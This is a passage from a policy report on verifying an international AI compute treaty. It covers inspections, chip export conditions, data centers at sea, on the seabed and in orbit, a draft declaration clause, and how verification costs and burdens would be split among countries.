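But China would have a much larger role under the draft than it has in the nuclear arrangement. It would help govern the agreement and receive everything the technical body learned. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese government inspectors, since China claims the island and has not ruled out using force.

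As a compromise, the technical body could send inspectors from other countries and give China only their conclusions. China might accept this if it could choose some of the sites and have experts examine the inspection equipment beforehand. It would probably ask for similar limits on American inspectors at some of its own sites.

### Chip deals and export licenses

The United States already attaches conditions to foreign data centers when it controls their chip supply. The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in exchange for access to NVIDIA chips and other American technology. A program that the US Commerce Department created in October 2024 let foreign data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment if they accepted on-site reviews by American officials and reported regularly.

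Such conditions can affect non-American companies too. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project abroad for which they had GPU information. The conditions give the United States much less influence over sites that use Huawei chips.

Treaty inspectors could use the delivery records from these arrangements as a starting count. A site that had admitted American officials would already have escorts, visitor rules and a list of areas to protect. A treaty could copy the requirements for reports and visits, but have the reports go to the technical body instead of to one government.

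Relying on the existing conditions would be risky because a single government can change them. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted where companies could store the parameters of advanced models and set security requirements for the data centers that held them. Shah and Feldman describe that rule as effectively dead.

The conditions can also conflict with a treaty's purpose. American deals are partly meant to keep advanced chips away from China, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give Chinese inspectors access to those chips. The American and Emirati governments would at least have to agree that an inspection did not count as an AI tie with China before those inspectors could visit Stargate UAE.

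## Data centers at sea, under water and in orbit

A treaty that makes only the host state declare clusters could leave out those on ships, on the seabed or in orbit, because they may be outside every country's territory. Very little AI computing happens in such places today. But in November 2026 the United States authorized one company to launch up to a million data center satellites, so the gap could become important while a treaty is in force.

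### Authority at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives states different powers at different distances from the coast. The United States never joined the convention, but it treats most of these rules as customary law. A ship's legal position depends largely on its flag state, the country where the owner registers it.

| Zone | Fixed installation | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast | Coastal state (Article 2) | Coastal state, though foreign ships may pass through (Article 17) |
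| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) | Coastal state, if the installation has an economic purpose (Articles 56 and 60) | Mostly the flag state (Articles 58 and 92) |
| High seas | Not specified; probably the owner's home state | Flag state (Article 92) |

A foreign ship carrying a data center could not rely on the right to pass through the territorial sea while anchored to run a training job, because Article 18 requires passage to be "continuous and expeditious". Article 60 requires due notice of any new installation in the exclusive economic zone, so a secret commercial data center there would break existing law. Article 60 does not mention military installations, and states disagree about whether a foreign navy needs permission to place one.

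The convention defines neither "ship" nor "installation". A vessel that sails under its own power is clearly a ship, but a barge that stays moored for years and gets its electricity from shore is more like a building. In the economic zone, which state has authority over the barge depends on whether it counts as a ship or an installation. An owner who wanted to avoid declaring a barge could call it a ship and register it in a country outside the treaty.

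Shipowners can easily register their ships abroad. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but many owners register in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands with little other connection to those countries. On the high seas, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy, unless a treaty between the states allows more (Article 110). The parties to an AI treaty could therefore agree to boardings in advance. The United States made such agreements with Liberia and Panama in 2004 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Warships and ships on non-commercial government service are immune (Articles 95 and 96), so inspectors would need the flag state's explicit consent to board them.

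### Projects under water and afloat

James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser surveyed underwater projects in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026. The best documented is Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and had no GPUs. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen and had no technicians inside to jostle the equipment. Nobody could repair the servers that failed. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and many observers suggest it did so because sealed machines are hard to service and upgrade.

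Only one company, Highlander of China, operates underwater data centers commercially. At its site off Hainan, it installed one commercial module in 2023 and another, with about 400 servers, in 2025. It wants to eventually have 100 modules there with a combined speed of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the finished site would have the computing power of only about 2,000 H100s.

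Highlander's newer site, near Shanghai, started operating in May 2026 at 2.3 megawatts and has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts. Most of its power comes from an offshore wind farm, and it is not completely submerged. Its 192 racks average about 12 kilowatts each, roughly a tenth of what 72 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips use at the Meta site described earlier, so the site probably isn't filled with frontier AI chips. Highlander has not disclosed which chips either site uses.

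Other projects are mostly plans. Subsea Cloud, an American company, advertises pods of about one megawatt, but Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that any are operating. NetworkOcean, an American startup, has proposed barges that could eventually draw more than 200 megawatts. It has not yet deployed its first 0.5-megawatt test capsule, and two California agencies have said it lacks permits. In 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, a sister company of the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership, announced plans to convert a ship into a floating data center by 2027.

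### Could a state hide 100,000 chips on the seabed?

Teague and colleagues also considered whether a government could secretly train a frontier model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that the cluster, including its servers and network, would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Submarine power cables already carry several times that, and seawater would remove the heat. The government would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No verified underwater project has reached 2 megawatts per pod.

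Maintenance would be much harder. Large clusters constantly need someone to reseat a connector, clean an optical fiber or replace a switch. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians can fix many of these remotely, but a sealed pod would need a lot of spare equipment to make up for the failures they can't fix. Teague and colleagues think a determined state could manage this at great cost and with long delays.

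Interruptions would be less of an obstacle for small clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would fit in one pod and have an interruption about every two days, or only about six during a 12-day run to the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues. It would still be easier to hide 1,000 chips in a warehouse, though for reasons other than maintenance.

Outsiders would have the best chance of noticing a large site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Most of them broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can monitor those yards too. However, a government could lay the cable before the treaty took effect, or pass it off as part of a wind farm.

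Once the pods are running, the sea hides most of their heat. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming from the volume of water that carries the heat away:

temperature rise = waste heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C

That rise is no larger than the sea surface's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster than the 0.17 meters a second assumed here. In a calm lake the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a data center would be hard to hide in sheltered water.

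Sound carries further, and a floating microphone might detect the pods' transformers, which would hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, from 5 to 20 kilometers away. This range is a rough estimate, since the estimated loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms also hum at these frequencies, so inspectors would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm what they had found.

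For a site close to the coast, the microphone would usually have to be inside the 22-kilometer territorial sea, where foreign ships may not gather intelligence. A site farther out, in the economic zone, would be easier to listen to. Foreign ships can sail freely there, and Article 60 normally limits the safety zone around an installation to 500 meters. China and some other states object to foreign military surveillance in their economic zones, so a treaty should explicitly permit listening there.

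Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating government would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the chips and deliveries attract less attention. This seems right for now, though better underwater robots would make access for technicians less important. An AI treaty needs rules for the seabed, but inspectors should spend most of their time searching on land.

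### Authority over a satellite

Space law assigns each satellite to a country much as the law of the sea assigns a ship to its flag state. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. The Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, allows only a "launching state" to register an object. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site. If several states qualify, Article II of the convention requires them to agree on which one will register the object.

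A satellite's country of registration is harder to change than a ship's flag. But if an American company sells a satellite in orbit to a company in a country that had no part in the launch, the buyer's country cannot register it. The United States would keep jurisdiction over a satellite that a foreign company controlled.

Article IV of the Registration Convention requires the registering state to tell the UN the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's "general function". The state need not mention the chips on board. The report is due only "as soon as practicable", which can be months after launch. Some satellites have never appeared on any register.

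Governments are also responsible for what their companies do in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to authorize and continually supervise private activities there. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, says this makes the United States responsible for SpaceX's satellites. An AI treaty would have to specify that this supervision includes reporting the chips in orbit.

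### What is in orbit, and what is only planned

The satellites launched so far carry very few AI chips. Google put a refrigerator-sized satellite with four TPUs into orbit on October 1, 2026. Google built it with the satellite company Planet, and SpaceX launched it (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google runs the chips for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite cannot cool them for longer than that (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The satellite returned its first AI response later that month (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

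Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025. The 12 satellites' reported combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second equals that of two or three H100s if these are 8-bit operations.

| Project | In orbit by early December 2026 | Filed or planned |
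|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Starmind | Apparently nothing | Up to 1 million satellites, with the first NVIDIA system due to launch in 2027 |
| Google's Suncatcher | One satellite with four TPUs | A network of linked satellites |
| Starcloud | One satellite with one H100 | Larger satellites |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | Apparently nothing | 51,600 satellites |
| Chinese groups | 12 computing satellites | An industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030 |

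SpaceX's plan, for a million satellites, is by far the largest. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved it on November 25, 2026. According to Newsweek, SpaceX must start deploying satellites by November 2033, have 10% of the million in orbit by 2035, and have half in orbit by November 2038. The approval does not seem to require SpaceX to launch all of them.

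Some of the technology now exists. The plan depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which reached orbit and released satellites for the first time on September 28 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). On December 1, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing system it designed with SpaceX for inference in orbit. Each unit has 72 GPUs, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*).

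SpaceX has warned investors that orbital AI computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). But its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years at most.

Even a small part of the plan would matter for a treaty. If each satellite carries one Kyber Galaxy unit, and each GPU counts as only one H100-equivalent, a single satellite has 72 H100-equivalents, more than four times the 16-chip threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues. At 8-bit precision and half its rated speed, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five months. A million such satellites would have 72 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the rough estimate given earlier for the current world total.

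### Declaring and inspecting a satellite

Inspectors can't visit a satellite in orbit, so they would have to count its chips on the ground. At the factory, they could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and seal the computing unit. They could then check the seal just before technicians enclosed the satellite in the rocket. They would also have to install any power meter before launch, and the meter would need its own way to sign readings and send them to Earth.

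The number of satellites would make this difficult. To have 100,000 in orbit by the end of 2035, SpaceX would need to launch about 30 a day from 2027. Reaching half a million by late 2038 would then take more than 350 a day. Inspectors could open only a random sample. As at Omaha, this would probably reveal large discrepancies but not small ones.

After launch, a satellite's chip count would be more reliable than a count on land. Nobody can add or remove chips without sending up another spacecraft, which other countries would probably notice. When the satellite burns up in the atmosphere, its chips are destroyed too, and tracking stations can confirm that it is gone.

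Starmind satellites should be easy to track. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that they will be 70 to 75 meters in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers. American rules adopted in July require satellite operators to share tracking data (FCC, 2026). SpaceX will also have to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed, and how many have communicated with Earth. A declaration could be based on these reports, but they will give the number of satellites, not the number of chips.

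Analysts could estimate a satellite's maximum power from its solar panels, much as they estimate a building's from its cooling towers. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. Suppose the panels turn a quarter of that into electricity, and 72 chips need 130 kilowatts, as GB200 chips do at the Meta site:

130,000 ÷ (1,360 × 0.25) ≈ 380 square meters

A satellite with half that area could not run all 72 chips continuously. Its radiators set another limit, because heat can leave a satellite only as radiation.

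Monitoring communications would reveal less. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites that communicate mainly by laser, with one another and with SpaceX's Starlink network. Other countries can monitor radio signals from the ground, but their receivers would rarely be in the path of a narrow laser beam between two satellites. Inspectors would need traffic records from the operator and from the ground stations that connect Starlink to the internet. Those records might show whether a satellite was answering users' questions, but not what it exchanged with nearby satellites.

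License applications can at least give early warning. SpaceX applied in January 2026, and the FCC published a notice on February 4, so other countries heard of the plan well before the first launch in 2027. Military satellites would be an exception because they don't need an FCC license.

A treaty also has to specify whether a constellation (a group of satellites that work together) is one facility. If each satellite were a separate facility, Google could launch hundreds with four chips each and probably never have to declare any. It is better to treat the whole constellation as one facility, so that its operator can file a single declaration with a line for each satellite. This matches the FCC's treatment of Starmind as one system. Scher and colleagues' definition of a covered cluster would probably have the same effect where satellites have fast laser links. Each launch would then count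 as a transfer of chips into a declared facility and require the 14 days' notice in their draft.

### A clause to close the gap

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers clusters "within their jurisdiction", which leaves too much to argument outside national territory. A clause in plain words could read:

1. Each party declares every covered cluster on its land, in its territorial sea, and on any installation at sea over which it has jurisdiction.
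2. Each party declares every covered cluster on a ship that flies its flag or a satellite on its register. If no state has registered a satellite, every party that is a launching state declares it.
3. Each party also declares every covered cluster outside all national territory that the party, its citizens or its companies own or operate.
4. Chips on different ships, pods or satellites count as one cluster if the same operator can use them together.
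5. No party allows a covered cluster to leave port, go under water or be launched until inspectors have checked its chips and installed the agreed seals and meters.
6. A declaration does not affect any claim to territory or waters.

The technical body would match overlapping reports, as it would for foreign-owned sites on land. The sixth rule is meant for places like the South China Sea, where a government might otherwise refuse to let a rival declare a pod in waters that both claim.

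A Greek company's ship might carry 5,000 H100-equivalents, fly the Liberian flag and anchor 100 kilometers off Portugal. If all three countries are parties to the treaty, Liberia must declare the ship and Greece must report it too. Portugal has a duty only if the ship counts as an installation, but the cluster appears on the register either way. If the company switches to the flag of a country outside the treaty, Greece still has to report the ship.

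The clause fails if the company then sells the ship to an owner in that country. But the computers need 5 megawatts, at about one kilowatt per chip, and a diesel generator of that size burns roughly 24 tonnes of fuel a day. The parties could refuse the ship fuel, spare parts and entry to their ports. They could not lawfully board it on the high seas without its flag state's consent, unless one of the exceptions in Article 110 applied.

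Suppose an American company places a 2-megawatt pod on the seabed 30 kilometers off Norway. Norway declares it as an installation in its economic zone, and the United States reports it as American-owned. Inspectors count the chips at the shipyard, seal the hatch and put a power meter where the cable comes ashore. Because the company has to raise the pod to replace a chip, inspectors can recount the chips at each repair. The clause would not expose a pod that Norway itself had hidden, so other countries would have to detect it by noticing the cable ship or hearing the transformers.

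A constellation of 1,000 satellites with 72 chips each is a harder case. Suppose an American company owns all of them, the United States registers 900, and New Zealand registers the 100 launched from its territory. Each country declares the satellites on its register, and the United States also reports the other 100 as American-owned. Under the fourth rule, all 1,000 satellites form one cluster of at least 72,000 H100-equivalents. A single satellite would need about 44 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 8-bit precision and half its rated speed, but the whole constellation could do so in 16 days if its laser links were fast enough for training.

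If the company sold 300 satellites to a buyer outside the treaty, the United States and New Zealand would still have to declare them, but neither country could make the new owner hand over its records. Launch licenses should therefore forbid such a sale unless the buyer accepts the treaty's checks and the seller can still switch the chips off.

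## The few countries that would carry most of the burden

The ships, pods and satellites in those examples belonged mostly to American companies, and a register of sites on land would be mostly American too. If every state joined, the United States would declare a great many sites, China fewer, and most other states almost none. Governments with many sites and governments with almost none could both find reasons to stay out of the treaty.

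### Where the computing is

The newest estimate uses customs records of exports from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) notes that this leaves 18% for all other countries combined. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world's total, but export controls leave it with slower ones.

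An older dataset gives the United States a similar share and China a larger one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 machines and puts the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15% in March 2025. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. The dataset covered perhaps 10% to 20% of world capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also warn that Epoch AI's Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds.

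Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may partly explain why it is lower than China's share by location. These five companies would therefore supply most of the data for a complete register.

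### How many countries would have a site to declare

Nobody seems to have published a count of countries by the size of their largest site. Epoch AI's site list covered about 27% of world capacity in July 2026, with three Chinese sites among the top 60 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The list has since grown to cover 46%, so the table may still omit some countries. The table's last column is a guess.

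| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Countries with a known operating site | Likely number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | United States, Malaysia | Three or four by early 2027 |
| 10,000 | The same two, plus China, Norway and Australia | 10 to 20 |
| 1,000 | No adequate list | Several dozen |

Malaysia is in the first row because of one campus in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates it at 584,000 H100-equivalents and lists the chip owner as unknown. China should join the row soon, because Epoch AI expects a new building to bring Huawei's Horinger site from 81,000 to 104,000 H100-equivalents around December 22. The United Arab Emirates will follow when the first phase of Stargate UAE opens.

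For the second row, a copy of Epoch AI's data from September, published by the visualization group Globaia, lists a Norwegian site with about 51,000 H100-equivalents and one in Melbourne with 46,000. There are probably many more such sites. If the world has roughly 33 million H100-equivalents, as estimated earlier, the 18% outside the United States and China comes to about 6 million, or ten times the capacity of the Johor campus. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million, which a telephone company or a science ministry can often afford.

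The list of countries can change quickly. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues named Australia among the American allies with no known major AI site in operation, but Epoch AI estimates that the Melbourne site opened that August. As of May 2025, Epoch AI listed plans for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. If all these sites are built, about eight countries will have one that large.

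Which countries carry the burden also depends on whether chips are measured by speed or by memory. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 213,000 of NVIDIA's H20 chips, which are slow because NVIDIA designed them to comply with export rules. In speed, they equal only 32,000 H100s. But each H20 has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, so the site has at least as much memory as about 256,000 H100s. A memory test like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues would already put China in the first row.

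### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2:

81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

Their 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the share could be from 3% to 13%. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000, which reduces Horinger's share to 5.5%. The new building would bring it back to 7%.

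Horinger is about two years behind the world's largest data center. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger reached that size in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024.

The gap seems unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 without foreign memory chips. It calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection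 for Horinger implies that each of these chips counts as about half an H100, so the cluster would have only about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

If the United States and China each agreed to open their three largest sites, the United States would be opening 3.3 million H100-equivalents and China about 250,000. Opponents in Congress could call that a 13-to-1 trade in China's favor.

China might still give up more information than the United States, even though it would have less computing to inspect. It can already learn a lot about American sites from public sources, while much less is public about Chinese ones. At Horinger, an inspector's count would replace a fourfold range of uncertainty with an exact number. Inspections would also confirm how far behind China is, and a list of serial numbers could expose smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion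 worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia. China would probably want a promise that it would not be penalized for chips in its first declaration.

The gap in computing power between Colossus 2 and Horinger hardly matters for a treaty with a low training ceiling. If all the chips at each site worked on one job at half their rated 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 minutes and Horinger in three and a half hours, so inspectors would need the same meters and seals at both.

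### Who bears each cost

Inspection is probably the cheapest part. The earlier estimate of $140 million a year for 275 inspectors comes to about $4 for each H100-equivalent in the world. The treaty's members would share that bill, while hosts and companies would pay for escorts and lost working time. But the work depends on the number of chips, so sites with slower chips take more work to verify. Horinger, in China, has 1.4 chips for each H100-equivalent, while a site with NVIDIA's B200s has 0.4. Inspectors would therefore have to count three and a half times as many chips at Horinger to verify the same amount of computing.

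The trade secrets at risk belong mainly to the big American data center owners and to tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A trailing company could gain from inspections if information about the leader's site leaked. Governments bear the risk at military sites.

Delay is the largest expense, and it falls on whoever is still building data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A delay affecting only the United States would also drop it from second to fifth in their ranking of ten countries for data center investment, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If a treaty slowed every country equally, the ranking would probably change little, but newcomers would still lose more. India would wait another year for its first gigawatt site, while American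 companies kept using the sites they already have.

The remaining burden is the risk of military attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran has already struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

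Like advance notices, a site list would add little danger for well-known commercial sites, because the Globaia file, which anyone can download, already gives their coordinates precisely enough to find the buildings. The list would reveal more about the half of world capacity that Epoch AI hasn't covered. Small host countries have the most to fear. A strike on the Johor campus, for example, might destroy most of Malaysia's computing capacity, whereas Colossus 2 holds about 6% of America's.

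States could reduce the risk with a sealed list. Each government would give the treaty's technical body a cryptographic fingerprint of every entry, a short code that reveals nothing about the entry but no longer matches if anyone alters it. Inspectors would pick codes at random, and the government would reveal only those sites. The codes would prevent a state from changing its list after learning where inspectors wanted to go. But other countries could not compare the unopened entries with their own satellite images, and would find it harder to notice a missing site. States could reasonably use sealed entries for military sites and ordinary entries for the rest.

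### Opposite complaints

American critics could say that their country would reveal the most, pay the most and have the most to lose from a leak. If a treaty made new sites slower to build or limited what they could train, states without large sites could instead complain that the leaders had built first and written the rules afterward. In a TIME essay summarized by Newsroom America, Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argues more broadly that billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for and how governments regulate it.

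Money alone will not let many other countries catch up. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of governments' disclosed investment in their own AI capacity. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds.

The strength of the complaint depends on the treaty. Under an agreement meant only to give warning, India or France could build as much as it liked, provided it sent the required notices. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could train a new frontier model, but American and Chinese companies would keep the ones they already have.

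The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, places the lightest inspection duties on the most heavily armed states. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their weapons and choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors, while all other members accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would handicap their nuclear industries. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to put American civilian plants under safeguards too. The offer had more political than technical value, since the United States was already known to have nuclear weapons.

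An AI treaty that set duties by the size of sites would put the heaviest ones on the leading AI countries, which looks fairer. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also gives the United States and China vetoes over inspections, so smaller states could still complain, as they have before, about who controls the rules. The NPT offered them help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate toward disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise, and they would probably want firmer commitments in an AI treaty.

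### Ways to share the burden

Inspection quotas could spread visits across countries. Suppose the United States had 200 declared sites, China 30 and Norway one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's formula of three inspections plus 5% of sites would allow 13 visits to the United States, four to China and three to Norway. An American site would have a 6.5% chance of a visit in a given year and a Chinese one about 13%, while Norway's quota would exceed its number of sites. Allocating visits in proportion to computing capacity would send 72 of every 100 to the United States, which Congress would dislike even more. A simpler rule would ignore countries and require a yearly visit to each site above a certain size and a random sample of the rest.

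Fees scaled to capacity would be cheap for everyone. The table splits the $140 million budget two ways: by the customs-based shares, and by the United Nations' scale for members' dues, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

| Payer | By computing capacity | By the UN scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $101 million | $31 million |
| China | $14 million | $28 million |
| All others | $25 million | $81 million |

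An AI treaty could fund inspections through general dues or through fees based on each country's data center capacity, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has precedents for both. Its members fund industry inspections through dues based on the UN scale, but a state that has chemical weapons normally pays for inspectors to verify their destruction. With capacity fees, a single country would supply most of the budget and could cripple the inspectorate by withholding its payment. Capping any country's share at perhaps a third would limit this risk. The parties should also base the fee on computing capacity, not megawatts. Horinger, in China, uses about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, so a fee based on megawatts would charge China more for the same computing capacity.

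Reciprocal visits are politically attractive because each side can show what it received in return. Matching them by capacity would be unreasonable, since one Chinese visit to Colossus 2 would entitle the United States to visit 18 sites the size of Horinger. One-for-one visits are easier to defend, especially if each country chooses which of the other's sites to see. The United States could then pick the Chinese sites it knows least about.

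Shared access to computing would do the most for states without large sites, but it would cost far more than the inspections. If the leading countries set aside 1% of the world's capacity, 150 countries could each use about 2,200 H100-equivalents. On chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, all of this shared capacity would need about 280 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of modern AI chips earn nearly $200 million a month, so sharing it would cost more than $6 billion a year in forgone earnings, over 40 times the inspection budget.

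It would also need supervision, because 2,200 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over five days. Providing internet access to a monitored site would be safer than shipping the chips. American politics may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their resources to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and a treaty that promised computing to all its members would work against that goal.

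Lowering the threshold would bring in more countries but shift little of the burden to them. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A lower threshold would therefore probably add more American sites than foreign ones. Small governments would also have to set up a reporting office for one or two clusters, though the technical body could provide forms and training.

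If the threshold for routine visits were 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would currently have many sites to visit in the United States, at least one in Malaysia and possibly none in China. Any American president would find that hard to defend. If the threshold were 50,000, they would also visit Horinger and the Norwegian site, and probably the two Chinese sites of similar size.
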